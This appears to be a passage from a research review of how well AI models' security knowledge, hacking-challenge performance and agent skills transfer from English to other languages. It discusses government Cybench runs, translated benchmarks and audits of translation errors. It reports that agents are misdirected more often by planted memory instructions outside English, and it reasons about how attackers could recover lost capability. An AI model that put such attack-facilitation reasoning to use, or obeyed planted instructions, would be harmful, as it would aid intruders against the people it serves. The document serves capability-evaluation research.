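Each kind of training narrowed the gap between the model's Korean and English scores. The gap between Swahili and English widened, because English rose by about 10 points between the original model and the code-switched one, while Swahili rose by 2.3. Specialised training can therefore leave a low-resource language further behind even when the training data includes that language.

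The Korean ratios may be too high, however, because some of the published figures conflict. Park and colleagues report that the code-switched model answered 23.8% of SecEval questions correctly in both languages, 38.8% in English only and 2.5% in Korean only. Its total Korean score should therefore be 26.3%, but the main results list it as 57.3%. For the English-only model, the same calculation gives 18.7%, compared with 50.1% in the main results. On the other two tests, the Korean figures for both models agree to within about a point.

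The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the lower figures are right, the Korean ratio would be about 0.66 after English-only training and 0.75 after code-switched training. The code-switched model would still score about 7 points higher, so the ranking of the methods looks more reliable than the size of the language gap.

### What code-switching seems to improve

Adding to the bilingual version only questions that mix languages inside the passage helped more (a Korean average of 59.4%) than adding only questions with the options in another language (56.3%).

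To find out why this worked, Park and colleagues had each version of the model translate Korean test questions into English. The versions that translated better also kept more of their English score when answering in Korean. On CyberMetric the correlation was 0.998, but it is based on only a handful of versions of one model, all with closely related training. They also compared the versions' internal activity just before they began to reason. The code-switched version represented the English and Korean forms of a question more similarly than the others did.

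This suggests that the model got better at connecting Korean questions to knowledge it already had in English. If so, translating the questions into English first might work just as well. The English-only version scored 67.0% on the original English questions, compared with 61.5% for the code-switched version on the Korean ones. A good translator could perhaps provide most of that difference without any training in Korean. None of the versions that Park and colleagues compared used a translator in this way.

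### Weaknesses of the translated tests

Some of the measured gap may come from the translations. Three people with computer science backgrounds checked 20 Korean questions from each test and rated the translations' accuracy at about 4.2 out of 5. GPT-5.5 rated the same translations higher, at about 4.9. No human ratings appear for Swahili, Hindi or Japanese. An automatic quality measure gave Swahili lower scores than Korean, so a model could lose marks in Swahili because the translated question no longer makes sense.

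Park and colleagues also saved several checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages of training) and kept whichever did best on validation questions in the target language. They used a tenth of CyberMetric for validation and left it out of the final scores. Choosing a checkpoint this way is reasonable when the goal is a better Korean model, but it slightly favours the target language over English. A developer who trained and tested only in English might have kept a different checkpoint.

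A similar experiment in medicine used three Korean tests, two of which were originally written in Korean. Training on English medical questions raised the Korean average of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B from 22.7% to 26.6%, and its English average from 51.7% to 56.6%. This suggests that the transfer isn't just an artefact of translated tests. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B gained nothing in Korean, but it also gained less than a point in English, and there has to be an improvement in English before anything can transfer.

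### Security tests written in Chinese and English

Writing separate questions in each language also avoids bad translations. Two Chinese–English benchmarks do this and publish scores for each language.

Jing, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *SecBench*, tested 16 models on 44,823 multiple-choice questions, about 80% of them in Chinese. They also set 3,087 short-answer questions, of which only about 80 were in English. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, marked the short answers. These are the scores of four of the models:

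| Model | Multiple choice, Chinese | Multiple choice, English | Short answer, Chinese | Short answer, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5% | 85.7% | 83.5% | 90.3% |
| Hunyuan-Turbo | 95.6% | 89.0% | 81.9% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% | 73.1% |

All 16 models did better in Chinese than in English on the multiple-choice questions, but 14 of the 16 did better in English on the short-answer questions. The questions probably differ in difficulty between the two languages, which would explain both this reversal and why even Llama 3, whose training text was overwhelmingly English, did better in Chinese on multiple choice. Most of the questions came from a public contest in China, and Jing and colleagues left them untranslated to preserve their meaning.

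Results on *CS-Eval* (Yu and colleagues, 2024) were more mixed, with 13 of the 20 models scoring higher in Chinese and 7 in English. GPT-4 scored 88.0% in Chinese and 82.2% in English, while the newer GPT-4o scored 86.0% and 88.4%. Alibaba's Qwen-14B-Chat had one of the largest differences, with 80.0% in Chinese and 65.4% in English. The benchmark's description doesn't mention matched translations of the questions, so these differences can't be attributed to language alone either.

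The scores are still useful for comparing models, because the choice of questions should help or hurt each model equally. Qwen-14B-Chat scored 14.6 points higher in Chinese than in English, whereas Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.0 points lower, and the questions alone can't explain that contrast. Language ability evidently affects scores on security questions, but neither benchmark shows how much of a model's skill in English carries over to Chinese.

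### How far the results apply to attacks

The questions in all of these tests are about security in general, and many are about defence. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) treats such knowledge tests separately from evaluations of agents. A model as small as SmolLM3 would probably have solved very few agent tasks in any language.

Testing a frontier model on the same questions wouldn't settle the matter either. Keppler and colleagues found that leading models had perfect or near-perfect scores on a short version of CyberMetric, and scores that high would hide most of a language gap. Their questions about configuring one vendor's security products were harder, and no model they tested scored above 62.4%. A translated version of those questions would leave more room for a gap to appear.

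## Hacking challenges run in English, Korean and Japanese

In early 2025, a group of government institutes ran a model on capture-the-flag hacking tasks in English, Korean and Japanese. These tasks measure offensive cyber capability more directly than any security quiz, although only in small, isolated exercises. The institutes have not published the scores, but most of the set-up is public, which is enough to work out what the runs could have detected.

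### The February 2025 runs

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) is a short summary of the exercise, released for the AI summit in Paris. Half of the exercise tested safeguards in ten languages. The other half, led by the UK, tested the cyber capability of Mistral Large, a publicly downloadable model from the French company Mistral AI.

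The UK ran Mistral Large on Cybench and on an internal benchmark that France had developed. Korea and Japan translated the cyber benchmarks into their own languages, so that the Network could see whether the model did worse when the prompts weren't in English. The Network gives these totals:

| Benchmark | Size | Attempts at each item | Languages in the total | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 tasks | 10 | English and Korean | 800 |
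| French benchmark | 13,000 prompts | 10 | Not stated | 130,000 |

The Cybench total doesn't include Japanese. Japan separately compared Japanese and English on Cybench, but the Network doesn't give the number of runs.

Both benchmarks used a temperature of one. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at one the model samples from its own probabilities unchanged. Two attempts at the same task can therefore turn out differently, so the UK made ten attempts at each.

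Each attempt could last at most 100 messages. This limit disadvantages Korean less than a token budget would, because a message counts the same however many tokens it uses. It probably cut off few runs that would have succeeded. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Network's next exercise, in July 2025, successful runs averaged 28 messages and failed ones 133. Those figures come from other models and include an easier benchmark, so successful runs on Cybench alone may have taken more messages. Still, an agent that lost a few messages to a misread Korean sentence would often have had enough left to recover.

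Much less is public about the French benchmark. The Network calls the benchmark's items "cybersecurity related prompts" and uses the word "agentic" only for Cybench, so they were probably questions to answer rather than systems to break into. If so, the French results would measure offensive ability only indirectly, like the quizzes that Park and colleagues used.

### Which parts were in Korean

The Network refers to translated prompts but doesn't list what the translators changed. In the translated runs, the instruction language was Korean or Japanese, but the environment language was probably still English. Translating a Cybench task's starter files would require rewriting the text in a vulnerable program, then checking that the program still worked and the task could still be solved.

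Cybench also contains little prose to translate, and most of its tasks have very little that resembles the Portuguese meeting minutes in the museum example. Of the 40 tasks, 16 are about cryptography, 8 about web security and 6 about reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The other 10 cover forensics, exploitation and miscellaneous puzzles.

Only the instruction changed language, so a small gap between languages would fit both of the opposing expectations about transfer. A large gap would be more informative, because it would mean that a few sentences of Korean were enough to make the model worse at tasks that otherwise consist mostly of code.

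Translation can also break a task. Seah and colleagues describe how translators who renamed a tool in the July exercise's fraud tests had to change the name in the tool itself and in every task or tool that referred to it. If a Korean prompt translated the name of a file that existed only under its English name, the agent might fail even if it understood Korean well.

*Work of the Security and Agent Model Subcommittee (Agents)* (Otsuka, Tsukiji and Hasegawa, 2026) describes a Japanese version of 361 agent-safety tasks and includes a diagram of which parts are in which language. The task files and the simulated characters' lines are in Japanese. The opening instruction, which only tells the agent to read the task file, is still in English, as is a fallback character that responds when the agent asks a human a question. The tasks test whether agents behave safely, not how well they attack,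 and the slides give no scores by language. But a similar diagram for the Korean Cybench would make clear what a "Korean" score refers to.

### No public scores by language

None of the institutes appears to have published Mistral Large's success rates in English, Korean or Japanese on either benchmark. Singapore AISI's version of the summary (2025), which has the same title, gives the same settings and sample counts but no results. The long evaluation report that followed, Vij, Chua and colleagues' *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), is about the safeguard half. One of its datasets comes from a collection called CyberSecEval, but that dataset tests whether a model resists instructions designed to override its rules, not whether it can hack.

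The national institutes' own pages don't supply the missing information. Slides from Korea AISI list Cybench among the benchmarks and summarise the results of the whole exercise in three points: testing took place in ten languages, grading is subjective and translation imperfect, and automatic evaluation has limits. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* links to the reports on both exercises but not to a separate report on the Japanese–English comparison. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the exercise only as a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

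The Network reports that the results of the cyber runs were quicker to review and easier to compare across languages because members agreed on common prompting methods at the start and ran everything in Inspect, the UK institute's open-source testing framework. They had not agreed on such methods before a pilot in November 2024. Members also read transcripts of the runs, which would show, for example, whether Mistral Large switched to English after reading a Korean prompt, but the Network has not published what they found.

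### What 400 attempts per language can detect

Even with the scores, a reader would need to know how large a gap the test could pick up. Forty tasks with ten attempts each make 400 attempts per language. Suppose that Mistral Large succeeded 15% of the time in English, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that luck in individual attempts is the only source of error. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to luck, is then

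one score: √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 400) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

language gap: √(1.8² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

If the model were equally good in both languages, chance alone would produce a measured gap of more than 5 points, in either direction, about one time in 20. By the usual convention, evaluators would treat only a gap larger than that as real. If the true gap were exactly 5 points, the measured gap would exceed this threshold only about half the time. For it to do so four times out of five, the true gap has to be about 7 points, or 2.8 standard errors. The Korean score would then be 8%, so the model would succeed only slightly more than half as often as in English.

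The test would usually miss smaller losses. Park and colleagues' small model had a Korean transfer ratio of 0.82 on security quizzes after training on English security questions. The same ratio here would mean a Korean score of 12.3%, and the test would detect that difference only about one time in five. Detecting it four times out of five would take roughly 65 attempts at each task in each language.

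The result depends on the English score. This table repeats the calculation for other scores, again with 400 attempts per language:

| English score | Standard error of the gap | Gap detected four times in five | Share of English successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 points | 4.3 points | 86% |
| 10% | 2.1 points | 5.9 points | 59% |
| 15% | 2.5 points | 7.1 points | 47% |
| 50% | 3.5 points | 9.9 points | 20% |
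| 95% | 1.5 points | 4.3 points | 5% |

An English score of 15% may be too high an estimate for Mistral Large. The two unnamed open models in the July exercise averaged 10.5% and 8.2% on Cybench at the same temperature. If Mistral Large performed at that level in English, the test could reliably detect a drop in Korean only if the model lost more than half of its successes.

The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that the model always solves 4 of the tasks, solves another 4 half the time and never solves the other 32. Its average is still 15%, but only the 4 tasks it solves half the time add noise. The standard error of the gap falls to 1.1 points, and the test can reliably detect a gap of about 3 points.

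That greater precision applies only to these particular tasks. Evaluators usually want to know about hacking tasks in general, and the effect of language probably differs from task to task. If the true gap had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, a sample of 40 tasks would leave a standard error of about 3 points (20 ÷ √40), however many times the model tried each one. Beyond a certain point, reducing the error further requires more tasks. Similarly, Seah and colleagues found that going from five attempts to ten did little to reduce the uncertainty in their success rates.

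Partial credit could give more information from the same 40 tasks. Cybench divides each task into subtasks, each with a question and an answer, and Zhang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o got four out of five right. A model that rarely captures a flag in either language may still get further in English, and the subtasks would show where it got stuck in Korean. The subtasks also contain more prose, so translating them would test comprehension more thoroughly.

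The French benchmark could detect much smaller gaps because it is so large. If half of its 13,000 prompts were in English and half in Korean, and the model answered about half of them correctly, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.9 points, even counting each prompt only once. A true gap of 2.5 points would be detectable. The 130,000 runs could therefore measure the gap precisely, although probably in security knowledge and not in the ability to break into systems.

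### How much Cybench scores move without a change of language

The July 2025 exercise used Cybench again but did not vary the language of the cyber tests. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, only the separate tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information used several languages. For the cyber tests, testers ran two open models on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 easier tasks, and varied the temperature, number of attempts, token limit, prompts and tools.

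These tests are still useful here because they show how much scores can change for other reasons. On InterCode, telling the models to reason step by step and giving them a worked example lowered one model's average from 56.5% to 50.8% and the other's from 67.5% to 62.8%. On Cybench, where scores were already low, no reported prompt change moved an average by more than 1.5 points. A statistical analysis of all the runs found no significant effect of the prompt, so some of these differences may be noise. The edits also changed the prompts more than a faithful translation would. Still, the InterCode drops of about 5 points are as large as many of the language gaps that evaluators would be looking for.

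Temperature affected one of the two models and had little effect on the other, though Seah and colleagues and the UK summary differ on which one. The February runs used the same temperature for every language. A temperature that suits a model in English could conceivably produce more mistakes in Korean, but nobody has published a test of this.

UK AISI also reports that the models ran into bugs in the virtual machines, such as missing files, on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. These tasks could still be solved in other ways, but weaker models didn't always find those ways. Such bugs lower the score in every language and leave fewer tasks on which a gap between languages could appear.

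### A later Japanese translation of Cybench

The only later run of Cybench in another language found so far comes from the same Japanese project that translated the agent-safety tasks. In *JAI-Trust*, Otsuka (2026) describes how the project machine-translated the 20 Cybench items it rated most severe. Security experts then corrected the Japanese, leaving variable names and code in English so that the prompts would still work. The project gave the English and Japanese versions to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

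An automatic grading service rated all 20 English responses as safe, but only 19 of the 20 Japanese ones. The difference is a single response, which a second run might have reversed, though Otsuka describes it as a clear drop of 5 points. The project also translated 60 items from three other benchmarks. Over all 80 items, the model gave 75 safe responses in English and 73 in Japanese.

The project reported how often responses were safe but not how often the model captured a flag, so these figures can't show whether the model is worse at hacking in Japanese. The grader might also have marked a response as safe when the model tried to solve a task and made no progress.

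Otsuka also points out that the best models now solve almost all of Cybench. Repeating the February 2025 runs with one of those models would largely remove the statistical problem, because even a loss of 5% would be detectable (bottom row of the table). But near-perfect scores in both languages would be weak evidence about harder attacks. The Japanese project plans to build its own cybersecurity and agent datasets in Japanese next.

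## The same agent tasks in twelve languages

Researchers have published scores for each language from several tests of ordinary agent tasks, but not from the hacking runs of February 2025. In *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) at Fujitsu and the language-model developer Cohere translated four English benchmarks for agents into eleven languages and measured how far the scores fell. None of the four measures offensive cyber capability, but two of them, GAIA and SWE-bench, are reasonable proxies for parts of an attack, because intruders also search documents for facts and work with unfamiliar code.

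| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent does | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 165 | Answers research questions that take several steps, often using attached files | Match with a reference answer |
| SWE-bench | 100 | Deals with reported bugs in real software | The software's own tests |
| MATH | 140 | Solves hard school-level maths problems | Match with a reference answer |
| Agent Security Benchmark | 400 | Does routine jobs with tools while an attacker tries to misdirect it | Whether the attack works |

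That makes 805 tasks, or 9,660 with the translations, and the agents attempted each one three times. Each benchmark had its own agent and its own OpenAI model. The GAIA agent used o1, a reasoning model from 2024, and Hofman and colleagues turned off its web search in every language.

### Translating the tasks

Most of the translation was automatic:

1. Google Translate produces a first version, leaving code, equations and web addresses untouched.
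2. A language model checks whether this version keeps the meaning. If it doesn't, the model translates the English from scratch.
3. If it does, the model improves the wording.
4. A last check looks for invented or missing content. If it finds any, the pipeline goes back to Google's version.

Native speakers then reviewed about a quarter of the translations. They judged 94.2% of these answerable, meaning no translation mistake would prevent an answer. The rate ranged from 88% in Japanese to 99% in Brazilian Portuguese, but the published tables don't include Chinese. The reviewers compared the English question with the translated one, but they weren't told to check the translated reference answer.

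Only the instruction changed language. Files, code and tools stayed in English, and the agents were free to reason in English. Hofman and colleagues argue that many people already use agents this way, and that keeping the environment fixed isolates the effect of understanding the instruction. In the museum example, the request to open the archive would be in Portuguese, but the archive's minutes and catalogue would be in English.

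### Where scores fell

Language made a large difference on GAIA, where the average score fell from 47.4% in English to 35.8% in the other languages. It made little difference on SWE-bench or MATH. Because the benchmarks used different models, Hofman and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5-mini throughout and found the same contrast:

| Benchmark | English, original model | Reported gap | English, GPT-5-mini | Gap, GPT-5-mini |
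|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.4% | 11.6 points | 55.3% | 9.1 points |
| SWE-bench | 31% | 1.3 points | 32% | 0.3 points |
| MATH | 51.4% | 0.1 points | 82% | 0.9 points |

The 9.1 comes from averaging the scores for each language; the paper's summary gives 10. These differences are in percentage points, although the paper calls them "relative". The relative loss on GAIA was 11.6 ÷ 47.4, or about 24%, a transfer ratio of 0.76. GPT-5-mini lost about 17% of its English score.

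The small gaps are uncertain because scores vary between runs. The three English runs on SWE-bench scored 29%, 33% and 31%, so the English average alone has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The true gap could be anywhere from zero to almost 4 points, or about an eighth of the English score.

The reported gap of 0.1 on MATH doesn't match the scores for individual languages, which give an average gap of 1.4 points in one table and 2.7 in another. Scores also varied widely between languages, even though the benchmark is mostly symbols. The score in Korean was 41.9%, 9.5 points below English. Scores in Hindi and Japanese were about 7 points below English, and the score in Spanish was 2 points above. Bad translation doesn't obviously explain these differences, because reviewers found more of the Korean problems answerable than the Arabic ones, yet the score didn't drop in Arabic.

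The effect was also large on the security benchmark, where attackers succeeded against the agent 32.7% of the time in English and 47.3% on average in the other languages. (The original test already used GPT-5-mini, so the rerun adds nothing here.) These figures measure how easily someone can misdirect the agent, for example with instructions planted in its memory, not how well the agent can attack others. An agent could well be easier to misdirect in Korean than in English and also worse at hacking.

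### The amount of translated text

Hofman and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much of the agent's input is translated. A translated GAIA question is almost entirely in Korean or Arabic, while a translated bug report comes with a lot of English code. When they plotted the gap against the translated share of the input, benchmarks with a larger share had larger gaps.

The GAIA agent lost only 1 or 2 points on MATH, which rules out the explanation that it is just bad at languages. For tasks that an agent had solved only in English, they also compared its first plans from the English and other runs with the English instruction. The plan from the English run was closer to the instruction in 85.7% of cases on GAIA, against 25% on SWE-bench. This fits the idea that agents go wrong while reading the question, but an English plan may resemble an English instruction partly because they are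 in the same language.

But the explanation is based on only four benchmarks, and one of them measures resistance to attack. Of the other three, two have small gaps and GAIA has a large one, so any other difference between GAIA and those two would fit the results equally well. The most obvious candidate is scoring. SWE-bench runs the software's tests and most MATH answers are numbers or formulas, but on GAIA an agent can lose a mark because a translated reference answer is wrong.

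### Translating the prompts back

To find out how much of the loss came from the language of the prompt, Hofman and colleagues translated the prompts back into English before the agent saw them. The average on GAIA rose from 35.8% to 42%:

share of the loss recovered = (42 − 35.8) ÷ (47.4 − 35.8) = 6.2 ÷ 11.6 ≈ 53%

Letting the agent decide for itself whether to translate raised the score to 40.9%, which recovers about 44%.

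The 5.4 points that translation didn't recover are at least as likely to come from translation errors as from a weakness in the agent. Hofman and colleagues attribute this loss to deeper limits on how agents reason across languages, which is hard to accept because the agent was reading the translated prompts in English and could reason in English. A question translated from English to Arabic and back may have lost a detail, and translating the agent's answer back for scoring added another chance of a mismatch.

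### Errors in the translated benchmark

A later audit supports this suspicion. Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026), in *GAIA-v2-LILT*, went through the MAPS translations of GAIA in Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese. In one task the answer was "CUB", the three-letter Olympic code for Cuba, and the Arabic version had the word for a lion cub. In another, the translation of the question gave away the answer. They edited between 81% of the tasks (German) and 100% (Hindi), then tested three newer models before and after. These are averages over the five languages:

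| Model | English | MAPS translation | Corrected translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.7% | 38.9% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9% | 41.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.4% | 38.8% | 60.0% |

The corrections removed 70% of the gap for GPT-5.4, 65% for Gemini and 52% for Claude. On the uncorrected tasks, all three models scored about the same even though their English scores differed by almost 13 points. Such similar scores would be expected if many of the tasks had become impossible for any model.

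The three authors work at LILT, which sells translation. Besides correcting mistakes, they adapted some tasks to a local setting (transcreation), for instance by replacing American highways with Korean ones. They tried to keep the difficulty the same, but some tasks may have become easier. Even so, wrong answer keys probably explain a good part of the original 11.6 points. The share may be smaller for o1 than for the newer models, because o1 would have failed many of the broken tasks anyway.

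After the corrections, Claude still lost about 24% of its English score and GPT-5.4 about 13%, with the largest losses in Arabic. The translated-share explanation may be partly right, but for a less interesting reason than Hofman and colleagues intended, since each extra translated sentence can introduce another translation error.

### Agents in a translated environment

*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the agent's surroundings change language too, which MAPS can't show. It uses GAIA2, a separate benchmark in which an agent works inside a simulated phone. The Meta team translated the instructions and the text in the phone's apps, such as emails and calendar entries, into ten languages. They used a shared list of terms to keep names consistent, so that the agent could find the people and events mentioned in the instructions.

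All seven models did worse outside English. When a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, the average gap ranged from 8.8 to 18.4 points. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest transfer ratio, at 0.89, and Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a small open model, had the lowest, at 0.67.

Caciolai and colleagues also estimated how much of Claude's gap was real. They had language models compare its failed runs with successful English runs of the same task and assign causes to the failures. People who checked a sample of 140 agreed with the assigned cause 91% of the time. About 55% of the gap came from the agent's own mistakes, 35% from faulty translation and 10% from faulty grading, so roughly 8 points of Claude's 14-point gap on a single attempt would be genuine.

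The losses also seem to depend more on whether success requires a detail in the text than on how much text is translated. Claude lost 12.6 points on tasks that involve searching for information but only 2.6 on tasks that require adapting to new events, although both run on the same kind of translated phone.

One such detail is the singular "contact" in the instruction "Delete my contact from the US", given when the phone holds two American contacts. In English, the singular conflicts with the two entries, and the agent asked which one to delete. Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian don't have to mark the singular, and in those languages the agent deleted both. The team classed this as a translation fault, but a Japanese speaker might well phrase the request the same way.

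Agents also behaved differently outside English. GPT-5.4 made 21.6% more tool calls, so it would use up a fixed budget sooner. Three models that the team examined closely used a slightly larger share of their calls to look things up and a slightly smaller share to act.

Across four Qwen 3.5 models, the gap grew from 8.1 points for the smallest to 12.7 for the largest. English scores also rose, and the transfer ratio went from about 0.55 to 0.60, so the largest model lost more points outside English but a slightly smaller share of its English score.

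### Coding tasks translated into Chinese

The small gap on SWE-bench seems to conflict with an older result. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multi-Lingual Bias of Large Code Models in Code Generation*, gave nine open coding models the same short programming problems in English and Chinese, and reported a drop of at least 13% with Chinese instructions. They calculated this as a share of the Chinese score. Taken from the English score, as elsewhere here, the drop is between 12% and 23%, or 4 to 8 points:

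| Models and programming language | English instructions | Chinese instructions | Language gap | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, Python | 37.3% | 31.8% | 5.5 points | 0.85 |
| Base models, C++ | 34.9% | 30.7% | 4.2 points | 0.88 |
| Base models, Java | 33.5% | 25.7% | 7.7 points | 0.77 |
| Instruction-tuned models, C++ | 46.8% | 41.4% | 5.4 points | 0.88 |

These problems describe a function in a few sentences, so the model relies mostly on the translated text, and misreading it seriously hurts performance. A SWE-bench agent can also read the code and run tests. The models were also small and mostly trained on code, and newer models read Chinese much better. The difference in tasks or the difference in models could explain the larger loss.

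Wang and colleagues also tried translating the Chinese instructions into English. Translating them one statement at a time with an outside tool closed about three quarters of the Python gap. When the models had to translate the instructions themselves, the average score fell to 12%.

Their training experiment is more direct evidence of cross-lingual transfer. Fine-tuning the base models on English coding examples alone raised the Python score by 10.5 points with English instructions and by 11 points with Chinese ones. The improvement carried over in full, but the models still scored lower with Chinese instructions, by almost as much as before.

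Other studies of translated coding tasks have had mixed results. *From Effectiveness to Efficiency* (2024) tested ten models and found that 12% of tasks had different outcomes in English and Chinese. *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (2026), which uses problems from real software, found that Chinese prompts worked well for Python. It also describes an earlier experiment in which GitHub Copilot did at least as well with Japanese prompts as with English ones. Some of the variation may have little to do with language, since *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts* (2026) cites evidence that even minor changes to a prompt consistently lower coding scores.

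All of these problems were originally written in English, so we can learn little from them about software built for other countries. For *Terminal-Bench-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write new coding tasks involving such software.

### What the pattern suggests for attacks

None of these experiments had an agent carry out an attack, so applying the results to offensive work is an inference. An intrusion mixes technical work, such as finding a flaw in source code, with reading, such as working out from someone's email where a company keeps its backups. The technical steps resemble SWE-bench tasks. If translation affects them similarly, translating only the instruction of a Cybench task should lower a capable model's score by a few points at most. The Korean runs of February 2025 would probably not have revealed a drop that small, because at an English score of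 15% they could reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more.

The reading steps are more like the tasks in GAIA and GAIA2. On those benchmarks, after corrections where available, leading models' success rates were between 10% and 25% lower than in English, and a small open model's was a third lower. These figures are rough guides at best, because reading a company's files is different from using a simulated phone.

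Most of an agent's loss in reading performance can carry over to an attack that is nearly all code. Suppose an operation has ten steps, all of them necessary. The agent does as well in Portuguese as in English on nine of them, and its transfer ratio is 0.8 on the tenth, finding a password in meeting minutes. The average ratio per step is 0.98, which makes the loss look trivial, but the chance of completing the operation falls by 20%. The loss would disappear if the agent found another way in that needed no password.

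Attackers can avoid some of these losses by translating the instruction into English first or by trying again. Claude Opus 4.7's gap on GAIA2 was 14 points with one attempt, 9.1 points when one success in three attempts was enough, and 17.5 points when all three had to succeed. Someone attacking a copy of a program on their own computer can easily retry after a failure. On a company's live network, a misread email could lead to a wrong login or a deleted file, and the defenders might notice before the agent can try again.

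## Coding tasks written for non-English systems

The experiments so far have mostly changed the language of the request, but someone who breaks into a Turkish or Japanese company also has to work with systems full of Turkish names or Japanese logs. No public benchmark seems to measure offensive cyber capability against such systems. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) uses four hacking benchmarks with a total of 240 challenges, in categories such as cryptography, forensics and web exploitation. One of the benchmarks, Cybench, has Korean and Japanese versions, but they are only translations of the original tasks. The Frontier Model Forum argues that translation is not enough, because a test should also capture the institutions and threats that surround a model in use.

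The closest proxy is *Terminal-Bench-LILT*, which LILT released in August 2026. It consists of 300 ordinary programming tasks, none of them attacks, with 30 in each of ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Serbian, Spanish and Turkish.

### How LILT built the tasks

Native-speaking programmers wrote most of the tasks, based on problems from their own work. About 10% came from an AI agent that proposed and built tasks for people to review. Each task has an instruction, a small isolated computer system with any files the task requires, and a set of automatic tests. Contributors wrote the instruction in their own language first, then supplied an English translation.

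Kim and colleagues accepted a task only if its difficulty came from the local language or culture rather than from hard engineering. The instructions could not mention this difficulty if ordinary adults or programmers in that country would know about it. If a task touched on law or medicine, its writer had to cite or attach the relevant rules. Reviewers rejected about a quarter of the tasks they saw.

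### Fitting Japanese log lines into 40 columns

In one task, a network team in Tokyo wants its log lines to fit a monitoring screen 40 columns wide. In English this is easy, because every letter takes up one column and a program can simply count characters. A Japanese character takes up two. Here is the first line of a correct result, from the example in the paper:

[WARN] 大阪DBのディスク高使用率は閾値変

The line has 24 characters, which fill 39 of its 40 columns because 9 are one column wide and 15 are two columns wide. The next character needs two columns, so the program has to leave the last column empty and start a new line. A program that counted characters instead of columns would try to fit another 16 on the line.

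The raw log also contains colour codes, which take up no space, and half-width katakana, a narrow form of one of the Japanese scripts. The instruction tells the agent to remove the codes and convert the katakana to full width. It doesn't mention two further problems that the tests check:

- Some characters, often in names, come with an invisible marker that selects a particular way of drawing them. The marker takes up no columns, but Python's usual length function counts it as a character.
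- The character 神 exists in two versions that look the same and have different codes. The team asked only for new line breaks, so the program must not swap one version for the other.

In the second problem, the obvious way to convert half-width katakana is NFKC, a standard Unicode operation that does it in one step. NFKC also replaces some of the look-alike characters, so an agent that uses it follows the instruction but damages the text elsewhere.

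Translating an English benchmark would not produce this task. If a translator put the instructions for an English line-wrapping task into Japanese but left the logs in English, a program that counts characters would still pass.

### Encodings, look-alikes, calendars and names

Other tasks involve text stored in older encodings. Before Unicode, different regions used the same byte for different characters. For example, the byte for the Arabic letter alif in one Windows encoding stands for Ç in another. LILT's *The Hidden AI Coding Gap* (2026) describes a model that read an Arabic file with the wrong encoding and didn't detect that the result was nonsense.

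Look-alike characters from different scripts also cause problems. Some of the tasks require spam filters that catch people who swap the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a". An agent may also have to convert dates between the Western calendar and a lunar one, such as Umm al-Qura, Saudi Arabia's official Islamic calendar. An agent that didn't recognise the calendar could mistake a record from the year 1447, which began in mid-2025, for a medieval one or an error.

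Normalisation, the conversion of different spellings to one standard form, can go wrong with Turkish usernames. Turkish has an i with a dot and an ı without one, and the capital of the dotless letter is a plain I. Python's default lower-case conversion turns I into i rather than ı, so a program that relies on it would treat "IŞIL" and "ışıl" as two people. The models usually failed a task that required finding duplicate accounts in a Turkish customer database.

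Scores varied across the benchmark's five categories. The averages here are for the three best models in the paper:

| Category | Tasks | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text conversion | 76 | Repairing garbled text | 68.7% |
| Interaction with the environment | 25 | Reading files in old encodings | 68.3% |
| Internationalisation | 52 | Displaying right-to-left text | 61.6% |
| Cultural and other | 129 | Converting dates between calendars | 57.0% |
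| Text handling | 18 | Comparing usernames | 54.1% |

Kim and colleagues suggest that models do better when a standard library already handles the task, and worse when the default tools get the local rule wrong. The Turkish example fits this, but there are only 18 text-handling tasks.

### Scores for six models

Kim and colleagues ran six models on every task five times, all with the same agent software. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives scores for the same models and software on 89 English tasks from the benchmark that LILT's is modelled on:

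| Model | LILT's tasks | English tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.1% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.2% | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.8% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.2% | 58.4% |

The columns cover different tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure a language gap. LILT's tasks could be harder. LILT chose authors partly for their ability to design tasks that challenge language models, and fewer than 10% of suitable candidates passed that test. The paper reports no scores for human programmers, which might have shown how hard the tasks are for someone who knows the local rules.

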